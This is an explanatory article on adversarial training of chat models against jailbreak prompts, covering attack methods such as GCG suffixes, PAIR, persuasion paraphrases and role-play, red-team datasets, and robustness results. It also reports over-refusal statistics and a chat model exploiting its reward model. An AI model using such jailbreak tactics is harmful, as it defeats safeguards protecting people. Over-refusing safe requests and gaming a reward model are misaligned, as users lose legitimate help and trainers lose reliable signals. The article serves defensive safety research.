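# Adversarial training of language models on discrete jailbreak prompts

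## What does training against jailbreak prompts involve?

Adversarial training on discrete jailbreak prompts is a technique for making chat models harder to misuse. A jailbreak prompt is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. "Discrete" means the prompt consists of real text or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), so a user could type it. Developers gather or generate prompts that defeat the current model, then train the model to refuse them. Computer vision researchers developed the method for image classifiers, and much of the difficulty in applying it to language models comes from the differences between images and text.

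### How a chat model learns to refuse

A developer starts from a base model, a network trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, give two reasons why a base model makes a poor product. It does not follow instructions, probably because internet text contains few instructions paired with answers, and it reproduces the bias and profanity in its training data.

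Two further stages of training deal with this. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example prompts with good answers and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more probable. For safety, some of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. People compare the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, then adjusts the chat model's weights to favor answers that the second model scores highly. Other preference methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), do without the second model and train on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

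The resulting model refuses most plainly worded harmful requests because training made refusals likely after prompts like those in the data. Other ways of asking for the same thing may fall outside that data, and safety training generally does not remove the underlying knowledge. Carlini and colleagues describe an early jailbreak of ChatGPT in which users claimed to be researchers studying harmful language models and asked for help writing examples of what a model should not say.

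### The min-max problem

Adversarial training adds the prompts on which the current model fails to the data, and keeps doing so as the model changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its standard mathematical form, for image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

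Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, drawn from a data distribution $D$; $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution; $\theta$ is the classifier's weights; $\delta$ is a change to the pixels, from a set $S$ of allowed changes; and $L$ is the loss, which rises as the classifier gets the label more wrong. The inner search looks for the allowed change that increases the loss most, and the outer update adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at that point.

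For a language model the inner search looks for a prompt. In the notation of *MIXAT* (2025), which introduces a training method of its own, the search is

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'\in N(x)} \log P_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid x')$$

and the outer update is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat{y},y_s)\in D_h}\Big[\log P_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x}) - \log P_{\theta}(y_s\mid\hat{x})\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{(u,a)\in D_u}\Big[\log P_{\theta}(a\mid u)\Big]$$

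In these formulas, $x$ is a harmful request and $N(x)$ is the set of prompts the attacker may use in its place. Each $x'$ is a prompt in that set, and $\hat{x}$ is the strongest one the search finds. $P_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid x')$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ answers $x'$ with the harmful answer $\hat{y}$, and $y_s$ is the safe answer, normally a refusal. $D_h$ is a collection of harmful requests, each with one harmful and one safe answer, and $D_u$ is a collection of ordinary prompts $u$ with good answers $a$.

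The outer update therefore has three parts. An "away" term lowers the probability of the harmful answer, a "toward" term raises the probability of the refusal, and a retain loss preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. The retain loss helps keep the model from refusing harmless requests. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, warn that fine-tuning only on harmful prompts paired with refusals quickly produces a model that refuses everything.

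For example, a user might ask for an email that impersonates a bank to steal passwords. The trainer records a refusal as $y_s$ and a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is the email", as $\hat{y}$. A short opening is enough, since a model that begins a harmful answer will continue it without further prompting, as Carlini and colleagues found. The inner search then tries different wrappings of the request, such as presenting it as material for a staff training course or spreading it across a piece of fiction. It measures how probable the compliant opening is after each candidate and keeps the candidate with the highest probability. The outer update changes the weights slightly to make the opening less probable after that prompt and the refusal more probable. In the same step, the retain loss penalizes the model for failing to help with harmless requests, such as writing to the bank about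 a lost card. The staff-training wrapper may now fail while the fictional one still works, so the trainer runs the search again on the altered model.

### Why the recipe from image classifiers does not carry over directly

Mądry and colleagues could solve the inner problem well. Their attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back inside the allowed range if needed. When they restarted it 100,000 times from random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, which suggested that one run finds an attack about as strong as any other gradient-based method would. If the loss stays small even at the worst allowed change, no allowed change can fool the classifier on that image. Their trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against the strongest attacks they tried,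 and 46% on a harder set of small colour photographs. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper whose full title includes the claim that the field "is not making any progress" on language models, count even robustness to small pixel changes as still largely unsolved.

Attacks on text are harder to compute than attacks on images because tokens can't be changed by small amounts. A pixel can become 1% brighter, but there is no token 1% of the way from "bank" to "river", so a gradient can only help identify which whole-token swaps might be worth trying. There are also many candidates, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. According to Jain and colleagues, an image attack during training takes one to five gradient calculations, while a text attack takes thousands of model evaluations. They estimated that GCG (Greedy Coordinate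 Gradient), the standard automatic search for token strings that jailbreak a model, requires five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in vision.

A weak inner search can also make a vulnerable model look robust. Carlini and colleagues ran two existing text attacks on Vicuna, an open chat model, allowing each to alter up to 30 tokens. The better one made the model produce toxic text in 8% of cases. They then tested the attacks on cases where a brute-force search had already shown that a working input existed, and the attacks still failed to find it. Later the same year, Jain and colleagues measured a 79% success rate for GCG on a version of Vicuna. They used a different set of harmful requests, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they are consistent with Carlini and colleagues' warning that the 8% figure reflected the attack's weakness more than the model's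 robustness.

Finding strong jailbreak prompts takes a lot of computation, so some methods train on continuous perturbations instead of real text. A continuous perturbation is a small change to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model. Projected gradient descent works on embeddings as it does on pixels. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still gives the computation needed to find strong prompts as the reason for this substitution. However, most perturbed embeddings match no text that anyone could type, and in the *MIXAT* experiments, models trained this way were vulnerable to several discrete attacks.

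Deciding which changes an attacker may make is a more fundamental problem than searching for attacks. With images, researchers allow only changes too small for a person to notice, since a model that labels a picture "dog" after an attacker has turned the cat in it into a dog is correct. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no similar limit, because a model should not produce harmful content in response to any input. Jain and colleagues add that nobody checks whether a chat prompt looks innocent, so an attacker gains little from subtlety and is limited in practice only by the model's context length, which is enormous. They proposed limiting the attacker's computing budget instead.

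In practice, $N(x)$ is the set of prompts that the trainer's chosen attack can reach, such as rephrasings of $x$ or $x$ followed by a string of fixed length. Training gives little assurance about how the model handles prompts outside that set. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarially trained models may refuse an elaborate optimized attack but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or in a less common language. The paper attributes this to training sets that cover too little of natural language, no matter how thoroughly the attack searches around each example.

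Training against jailbreak prompts also lacks the single correct label that a classifier has. A harmful request has countless harmful answers and countless acceptable ones, and no formula separates the two groups. The objective above uses one of each, so its inner search maximizes something narrower than harm. Driving $P_{\theta}(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x})$ close to zero shows that one particular harmful answer has become improbable after the prompts the search found, but the model might still comply in other words. A small loss therefore doesn't provide the guarantee here that Mądry and colleagues drew from it, and claims about robustness rest on attacking the finished model and counting the attacks that succeed.

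### Where the attack prompts come from

People write some of the jailbreak prompts, either as red-teamers, testers whom a developer asks to attack a model, or as ordinary users who circulate jailbreaks that researchers then collect. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, describes one such crowdsourced collection, JailbreakHub. Human-written prompts tend to rely on role-play, persuasion or a long conversation. Rando and colleagues argue that manual attacks are still better than automated ones at finding a model's worst case, because those tactics are hard to turn into something a computer can optimize.

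Other language models can also write the jailbreak prompts. In PAIR, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents in detail, an attacker model proposes a prompt, the target model answers, and the attacker revises the prompt based on the answer, aiming to succeed in as few queries as possible. PAP, a variant that takes less compute, rewrites a request according to a list of 40 persuasion strategies. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) update the attacker model's weights while it works on a particular target. They report an average success rate of 72.4% within 120 samples, against 55.9% for a baseline that only draws more samples.

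The remaining source of jailbreak prompts is automatic token search. GCG and similar methods append a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the harmful request and change the suffix piece by piece until the model is likely to begin its response by complying. The suffixes are usually gibberish that most people would never think of. Each source produces its own prompt families, or groups of jailbreaks that share a method, and a model that resists one family may not resist another.

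A trainer must also choose between generating all the prompts before training starts (a static set) and attacking the model again as its weights change (a dynamic set). The min-max problem strictly requires the dynamic approach, which takes far more compute when the attack is slow. *MIXAT* compares the two directly, using a method that trains on persuasive paraphrases with continuous perturbations on top. On Zephyr-7B, the share of 40 harmful requests that at least one test attack could get the model to fulfill was 12.5% with dynamic training and 25% with static training. On Llama3-8B, it was 25% and 52.5%. The Zephyr gap is only five requests, and the main results table lists the dynamic Zephyr model at 15% instead of 12.5%, so only the Llama gap is comfortably large. The perturbations were static as well as the paraphrases, so the test does not isolate the effect of regenerating the text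 alone.

### How researchers measure robustness

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests, or of test prompts, for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The rate means little without the attacker's budget, such as the number of attempts allowed. In *MIXAT*, sampling ten answers to each prompt at higher temperatures, which make output more random, left the average rate about the same but raised the chance that at least one of the ten was harmful.

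A real attacker can also switch methods, so the best-of-all attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests on which at least one attack in a set succeeds. *MIXAT* calls it ALO-ASR, for "at least one". This rate can be much higher than that of any single attack. In that paper's tests of a Zephyr-7B model that had gone through continuous adversarial training, no single attack succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests, but at least one attack succeeded on 70%. Two papers' best-of-all rates are comparable only if they use the same set of attacks.

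There are usually too many answers for people to check for harm, so researchers use a judge, a language model that labels each answer harmful or harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks four such judges against 6,642 human labels. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, one judge separated harmful from harmless little better than chance, and slightly worse than chance under one attack. Such errors can change how attacks rank by success rate. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, so the judge has thousands of chances to label a harmless answer harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the probability that an answer flagged as harmful really is.

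The human labels cover only answers that another judge had already flagged. They leave out plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges' accuracy over all answers is probably higher than measured here. They also leave out harmful answers that the first judge missed. The study did not include adversarially trained models, whose answers may also differ.

Evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. The usual test is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 safe prompts of ten types that resemble dangerous ones on the surface, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" or a question about killing a Python process. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts, such as a question about killing a person, which catch models that comply with anything. Röttger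 and colleagues read every answer themselves and distinguished full refusals from partial ones, where the model refuses and then helps anyway. Llama 2, with the system prompt Meta first shipped, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%.

Adversarial training can make a model refuse many more safe prompts while barely changing its scores on general ability tests. In *MIXAT*, adversarial training of Llama3-8B cut the best-of-all attack success rate from 90% to 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 60.8% to 59.1%, but its compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 98% to 40%.

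## What does human red-team data add to safety training?

Anthropic and Meta built the safety training of their early chat models around prompts that paid workers wrote to make those models misbehave. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, ran a smaller experiment in the same period and measured the effect more directly. All three reported that their models were harder to attack afterwards. There is less evidence that the human-written attacks, rather than safety training in general, caused the improvement.

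### From a conversation to a weight update

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic turned attacks into training data. A crowdworker tries to get the model to help with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery, or to use toxic language. At each turn the model offers two answers, and the worker picks the more harmful one. The conversation continues from that answer, so a worker who finds a weakness can keep exploiting it. Each choice gives one preference pair, in which the answer the worker didn't pick counts as the better one, and a typical conversation gives about four pairs.

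The pairs then train the second model in RLHF, called a reward model, which outputs a single score for an answer. Meta gives the usual loss in *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on the chat models of that name:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with any earlier turns, $y_c$ is the preferred answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Bai and colleagues interpret the gap between two scores as a prediction of which answer a person would choose. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer.

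Finally, the trainer runs the RLHF weight update on prompts from the same conversations. Anthropic's reward for an answer was

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{policy}_0)$$

where $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the reward model's score, the policy is the chat model in training, policy$_0$ is the same model before this stage, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far its answer probabilities have moved. The penalty discourages drift, but Anthropic set $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ to 0.001, and Bai and colleagues suspected that it made little difference.

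Each human attack is used twice in training. Comparisons of model responses to the attack train the reward model to recognize harm, and the attack prompt serves as training input for the chat model. Anthropic used 137,000 prompts from its collected helpfulness and red-team conversations, and added 369,000 that a language model wrote after seeing about ten human examples.

In min-max terms, people carry out the inner search and the reward model replaces the fixed pair of harmful and safe answers. This helps with one difficulty of that objective, since a reward model can give a low score to compliance in any wording. But the chat model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. To check for this, Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained chat models against only one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000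 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores, a sign that the chat model had begun to exploit its mistakes.

### Attacks on the trained models

Anthropic then tested its models against human attackers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They randomly assigned the workers to one of four kinds of model without telling them which. The first was a plain language model, and the second was prompted with 14 sample conversations that were helpful, honest and harmless. The third used rejection sampling, in which the model generated 16 answers and a reward model kept the two least harmful. The fourth was trained with RLHF. Each kind came in three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters.

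Rejection sampling made models the hardest to attack, while prompting with sample conversations made almost no difference. The rejection-sampling model is the prompted model with a reward model choosing among its answers, so the gap between them fairly cleanly measures what a reward model built on human comparisons adds without changing the chat model's weights. Ganguli and colleagues thought much of the rejection-sampling models' harmlessness came from being evasive. They also found that both rejection sampling and RLHF still left many harmful answers.

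The effect of model size is less certain. The team scored each conversation by the reward model's score for the model's worst answer, and by this measure RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, until the largest one matched rejection sampling. The workers' ratings of their own success, from 0 to 4, showed no clear trend with size. The first measure is partly circular, because RLHF trains a model to raise the reward model's score. The workers' ratings are also open to doubt, because when three reviewers judged a sample of 1,000 transcripts, their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

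Anthropic also trained on attacks against an older model than the one it was defending. Ganguli and colleagues directed 17,739 of the attacks at the 52-billion-parameter prompted model because those attacks supplied the reward model's harmlessness data. Anthropic refreshed its data about weekly for five weeks using its newest RLHF models, but Bai and colleagues report that those batches contained 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-team comparisons. For harmful requests, the training set was therefore nearly static and did not include attacks on weaknesses that RLHF had introduced or failed to fix.

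### Choosing the worse answer or the safer one

Bai and colleagues found that many of their earlier RLHF models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. They traced this to the red-team data. Workers had been told to pick the more harmful answer, which moved each conversation toward worse behaviour, so after the first turn the data had no examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. A flat refusal scored well and was easy to learn. The team reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and advised others to have workers choose the best answer instead. In an early trial, however, some workers got confused when they had to provoke harm and reward its absence at the same time.

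Unlike Anthropic, Meta asked its annotators for the safest answer. According to *Llama 2*, they worked from a list of risk categories, such as criminal activity or unqualified medical advice, and a list of attack styles, including false premises, misspelling, role-play and languages other than English. At first, they wrote both an attack and the answer the model should have given. Meta stopped collecting these demonstrations after a few thousand, because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's. From then on, annotators wrote attacks and compared the model's answers. Meta gathered new comparisons on the latest version of the model over five rounds of RLHF, which is closer to a dynamic training set than Anthropic's procedure.

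Meta also trained two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and included Anthropic's red-team data in the safety model's training data. The chat model's reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. In testing, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored that low.

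Meta compared two versions of the model, one trained with adversarial prompts in the RLHF stage and one trained without them. The version trained with them had higher safety scores and far fewer answers near the bottom of the scale. Meta then trained six versions on between 0% and 100% of roughly 100,000 safety examples, while keeping the number of helpfulness examples at about 900,000. Safety scores rose with the amount of safety data, and average helpfulness stayed level.

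However, Meta's own reward models produced all of these scores, and the safety model's choice matched human preferences in only 64.5% of its test pairs. The figure was 94.3% where annotators marked one answer as significantly better, so the model is more reliable on blatant failures than on subtle ones. Over-refusal also increased with more safety data. It stayed at about 0.05% on ordinary prompts but was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta wrote to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

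### Timing the attackers

Redwood's experiment isolates the effect of the attacks better, although it did not involve a chat model. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) had a language model add one sentence to a short excerpt of fan fiction, and trained a classifier to reject any sentence in which a character gets hurt. An attack succeeded if the classifier accepted such a sentence as safe.

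The team attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote examples by hand on a web page that showed the classifier's score, which gave 1,492 training examples. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those into 12,514 more. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements, which gave another 4,904. The team removed an ordinary example for every adversarial one it added, so each classifier trained on 166,210 examples and the improvement can't come from having more data.

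Contractors then attacked the first and last classifiers. With the tool, the average time to find a successful attack rose from 13 minutes to 26. Without it, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). On ordinary story continuations, the two classifiers performed about the same, each missing two or three of 2,447 injuries. The attack data helped only when someone was trying to break the classifier, so an average-case test would not have shown the benefit.

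Doubling the time is a real gain, but 44 minutes is not much of an obstacle to someone determined to cause harm. The contractors' results may also have overstated the classifier's strength. Their successful examples against the later classifiers tended to be borderline, with injuries implied more than described, but Redwood's researchers found more blatant ones with the same tool by using different tactics. Attacks on the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so those weaknesses had been there from the start and three rounds of attacks had not exposed them.

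### How the results compare across models

By 2024 there were enough chat models to compare the results of different safety training. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) tested 18 attack methods against 33 models on 510 harmful behaviours. Most of the methods were automatic, but they included a set of human-written jailbreaks. Attack success rates were similar within a model family, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, but very different between families. Across six families with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, size did not correlate with robustness, except that larger models were more prone to reproduce copyrighted text, possibly because smaller ones couldn't. Mazeika and colleagues contrasted this with Ganguli and colleagues' finding on RLHF models, but it agrees with the crowdworkers' own ratings.

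The 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models had the lowest average attack success rates in the study, lower than that of a model Mazeika and colleagues had trained directly against suffix search. GCG still succeeded on 31.8% of attempts against the smaller model and 30.2% against the larger. Every model did badly against at least one attack, though no attack worked well against all of them.

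Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training data and procedures matter far more than model size. Human red-teaming was a large part of Meta's procedure, so Llama 2's ranking is consistent with the idea that it helps, but the comparison can't isolate its effect. Llama 2's safety training also included a step in which the model answered adversarial prompts under an instruction to be safe, then learned to give the same answers without it. Over-refusal may also explain part of the ranking, since Llama 2, with its original system prompt, refused many of XSTest's safe prompts.

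### What human attackers miss

Anthropic paid most of its workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or less than $2 per attack. The workers considered about 35% of their attacks successful, so each successful attack cost roughly $4 to $5, not counting review. That cost rises as training makes the model harder to break. If workers take twice as long to find a successful attack, they must be paid for twice as much time. Ganguli and colleagues called the approach expensive and possibly slow at scale.

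The attacks also cluster around what the workers think of. About 50 of the 324 workers produced some 80% of Anthropic's attacks. Because pay depended on the number of conversations, some workers reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. The dataset had no attacks involving code, although the models had trained partly on Python. It also lacked an effective role-play attack that Anthropic's staff had found, in which the model took on a malevolent character. Workers sometimes asked for instructions for weapons or drugs, and they may not have had the expertise to judge the answers. Meta's list of attack styles addresses some of these problems, but a list drawn up in advance will also have gaps. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers sort attacks into 20 categories, many ended up under "Other".

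People also tend to stop at the first attack that works, whereas the inner search is supposed to find the worst case. Redwood's contractors could submit an example once its score fell below 0.05. The finished filter rejected anything above about 0.002, so some examples that counted as successes in training would not have got past it. Anthropic asked for one topic per conversation and paid by the batch, which gave workers little reason to look for a worse version of a successful attack.

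Because of these limits, researchers have moved toward automatic attackers. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) calls human red-teaming unscalable because it depends on creativity, manual curation and costly oversight. Human data can still be used to build automatic attackers. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) took Anthropic's red-team conversations, discarded those with more than one user message, and used a language model to turn each of the rest into a goal for an automatic attacker and a test of whether it succeeded. It used 5,000 for training and 654 for testing. Because the longer conversations were discarded, this data shows what people asked for but not how they steered a conversation over several messages.

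*GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model, trained by self-play, that OpenAI researchers used to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and other attacks. They report that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks that seek prohibited content. Rando and colleagues consider long conversations a tactic that is hard to automate, so human attackers may still have the most to add there.

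## Is it enough to fine-tune on a fixed set of machine-written attacks?

A developer can avoid the cost of human attackers by having a language model write the jailbreak prompts. The cheapest way is to generate the prompts once, before training, and then fine-tune the chat model to refuse them. This works well against new prompts of the same kind, but helps much less against other kinds or against an attacker who searches for new prompts after training ends.

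### The basic recipe

The trainer collects attack prompts, pairs each one with a refusal, mixes the pairs into ordinary instruction data and runs supervised fine-tuning on the mixture. This is the outer update of the min-max problem without its "away" term. The inner search happens before training starts, so the attack prompts don't depend on the model's current weights, and a training step takes no more compute than in ordinary fine-tuning.

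Jain and colleagues tried this approach in 2023. They fine-tuned LLaMA-1-7B, a base model, on the Alpaca instruction dataset, sampling a harmful prompt instead of an ordinary one 20% of the time. The harmful prompts were written by humans and came from Anthropic's red-team collection. The team wanted to avoid running GCG during training because crafting one attack string could take hours even on several GPUs, while their whole fine-tuning run took about half a day on four GPUs.

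The training had almost no effect on optimized suffixes. Without the harmful prompts in the mix, the model complied with 95% of plain harmful requests and 96% of those with a GCG suffix. With them, it complied with 94% and 96%. Training a finished Alpaca model on the mixture for another 500 steps gave 89% and 95%. Quality fell slightly on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The win rate dropped from 48.5% to 45.0% for the model trained on the mixture from the start, and to 47.4% for the one trained for the extra 500 steps.

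This result is little evidence of whether refusals carry over from ordinary attack prompts to suffixes, because the model barely learned to refuse. It complies with 94% of plain requests even without a suffix.

Jain and colleagues also tried restoring the "away" term, applied to the harmful answer recorded in the dataset. The model then answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". When they cut the share of harmful prompts to 10% and then 5%, it repeated a single token for almost every prompt. This is likely because a log-probability can fall without limit, so the loss keeps improving after the model has stopped writing sensible text.

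### Attacks written for the model in training

A model learns more from a fixed set of attacks if those attacks succeed against it before training. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) built such a set in *Rainbow Teaming*, using a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, such as role-play or misspelling. Each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far. At each step, one language model rewrites a prompt from the grid to fit a different cell, and the target model answers it. A judge model compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and the prompt that led to the more unsafe answer stays in the cell. After 2,000 steps against Llama 2-chat 7B, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid elicited unsafe answers.

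The team ran the search 15 times, trained on the prompts from 12 runs and kept the other three for testing. A larger Llama 2 model wrote the refusals. Fine-tuning cut the success rate of the 300 test prompts from 92% to 0.3%. PAIR's success rate on a separate set of harmful requests fell from 14% to 0%, although it was already low before fine-tuning.

However, the test prompts came from the same search as the training prompts, run against the model before fine-tuning. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the new prompts worked. The 39% is closer to what an attacker with the same tool could achieve, because the 0.3% covers only prompts that existed before fine-tuning.

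The team fine-tuned without ordinary data, and the model did not start refusing everything. Its MMLU score fell from 41.2% to 40.5%, and its average helpfulness score from a reward model fell from 0.518 to 0.513. It may have kept its abilities because it had already been through full chat training and 1,200 prompts is a small amount of further training. Neither score measures over-refusal directly.

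Attacks generated against one model may be of little use for training another. Samvelyan and colleagues found that 64% of the prompts they had optimized against Llama 2-chat 7B also worked on Mistral 7B, but only 1% of those optimized against Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2. Training Llama 2 on the Mistral set would therefore mostly teach it to refuse prompts it already refuses. Similarly, in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), some ready-made role-play jailbreaks failed even on undefended models, so the researchers generated more until they had a working attack for over 90% of their training requests.

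### Regenerating the attacks in rounds

Samvelyan and colleagues expected that alternating between search and fine-tuning would harden the model further, but did not test this. Ge, Zhou and colleagues had already tried a version of it at Meta in *MART* (2023). They started with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, and trained a second model to imitate about 1,700 hand-written attack prompts.

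In each round, this attacker writes new prompts modelled on those that worked in the round before. The target model answers them, and two reward models score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The prompts that drew unsafe answers become training data for the attacker, and the answers that score high enough on both scales become training data for the target. The helpfulness threshold removes curt refusals, such as one in the paper's examples that scores 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness.

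The method lies between static and dynamic training, since the prompts are fixed within a round and new in the next. It also differs from the min-max recipe in that the target learns mainly from prompts it has already handled well. Each prompt gets only one answer, so a prompt that breaks the target has no safe answer to go with it and trains only the attacker. Because too few answers were passing the thresholds, Ge and colleagues added answers that the target wrote under an instruction to be safe in the first round, and sampled several answers per prompt in the last. Both steps can also supply a safe answer to a prompt that had worked as an attack.

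After four rounds, the rate of unsafe answers to adversarial prompts fell by up to 84.7%, while helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed stable. The baseline model had little safety training, so much of that gain could have come from safety data of any kind. Safety had also stopped improving much by the last round. The attacker learns to write prompts in the same risk category and style as the ones it sees, so new rounds mostly add examples of known styles. A model can become very good at refusing those and still be vulnerable to a style missing from the seed prompts.

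### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Another way to improve a fixed set is to make it more varied. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched about a million logged chats and another large chat collection for jailbreaks written by users, and kept 16,850 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 identified the tactics in each prompt, and these formed about 5,700 distinct groups. The prompts used 6.3 tactics on average, compared with 1.8 in a sample of Anthropic's red-team data. The comparison somewhat favors the logged prompts, because the researchers had selected them for success, but it fits the earlier finding that paid workers tend to repeat themselves.

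The researchers then had language models rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven tactics at a time. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with answers, of four types:

- 50,050 plain harmful requests, with refusals
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers
- 82,728 harmful requests written as jailbreaks, with refusals
- 78,706 harmless requests written as jailbreaks, with helpful answers

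The last type includes a question about prejudice against left-handed people, wrapped in talk of coded language and ignored protocols. Without such prompts, a model can lower its training loss by refusing anything that sounds like a jailbreak, regardless of the actual request.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples plus 200,000 from WildJailbreak, and trained other versions without some of the four types of WildJailbreak example. With all four types, the model complied with 1.7% of the harmful jailbreak prompts in a held-out test set and refused 1.6% of the harmless ones. With only the harmful types, it complied with 0.2% of the harmful prompts but refused 54.4% of the harmless ones. Most of this over-refusal did not show up on XSTest, because its prompts are plainly worded. The harmful-only model refused 10% of XSTest's safe prompts, and the model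 trained on all four types refused 8.8%.

The harmless prompts also seem to have helped the model refuse unfamiliar attacks. On human-written jailbreak templates from another source, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the full model and 36.7% against the one trained only on harmful prompts. When the researchers trained on jailbreak-style prompts alone, the rates were 16% with the harmless prompts and 44.3% without them. This may be because a model that sees the same jailbreak wording around harmless and harmful requests has to learn to judge the request itself.

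Training on plain requests also helped. A model trained only on jailbreak-style prompts complied with 20.8% of plain harmful requests, against 3.1% for the full model. When a model was trained only on plain requests, jailbreak prompts succeeded 57.5% of the time. But the paper's jailbreak tests all used fixed prompts, and the 1.7% comes from prompts generated by the same process. Like the 0.3% in the Llama 2 experiment, these results are for attacks that were not adapted to the model's training.

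### One attack family, tested against several

*MIXAT* trains a comparison model, PAP-AT, only on persuasive paraphrases and then attacks it with several other methods. The paraphrases come from PAP, with a persuasion strategy picked at random for each request. The target answer is always "Sorry, I can't do that", and the retain loss uses ordinary conversations. The procedure does not select the paraphrases that work best on the current model, so PAP-AT is much like training on a static set, although the paper does not call it one.

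On Zephyr-7B, a chat model with little safety training, the success rate of paraphrase attacks fell from 87.5% to 2.5%. Protection carried over well to other attacks that write fluent text. PAIR fell from 97.5% to 15%. TAP, which branches and prunes its attempts as it rewrites a prompt, fell from 85% to 5%, and AutoDAN, which evolves new prompts from human-written jailbreaks, fell from 90% to 2.5%. GCG still succeeded on 55% of requests, down from 85%, and a collection of human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 57.5%. For 77.5% of requests, at least one of the attacks worked. These rates again come from only 40 requests, and another set of tests in the same paper gives 32.5% for PAIR and 47.5% for GCG, so small differences mean little.

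That other set of tests also shows that a fixed test can understate a model's vulnerability. Suffixes that GCG optimized against the undefended Zephyr worked on the PAP-AT model for 20% of requests, fewer than the 25% that succeeded with no attack. Suffixes optimized against the PAP-AT model itself worked for 47.5%.

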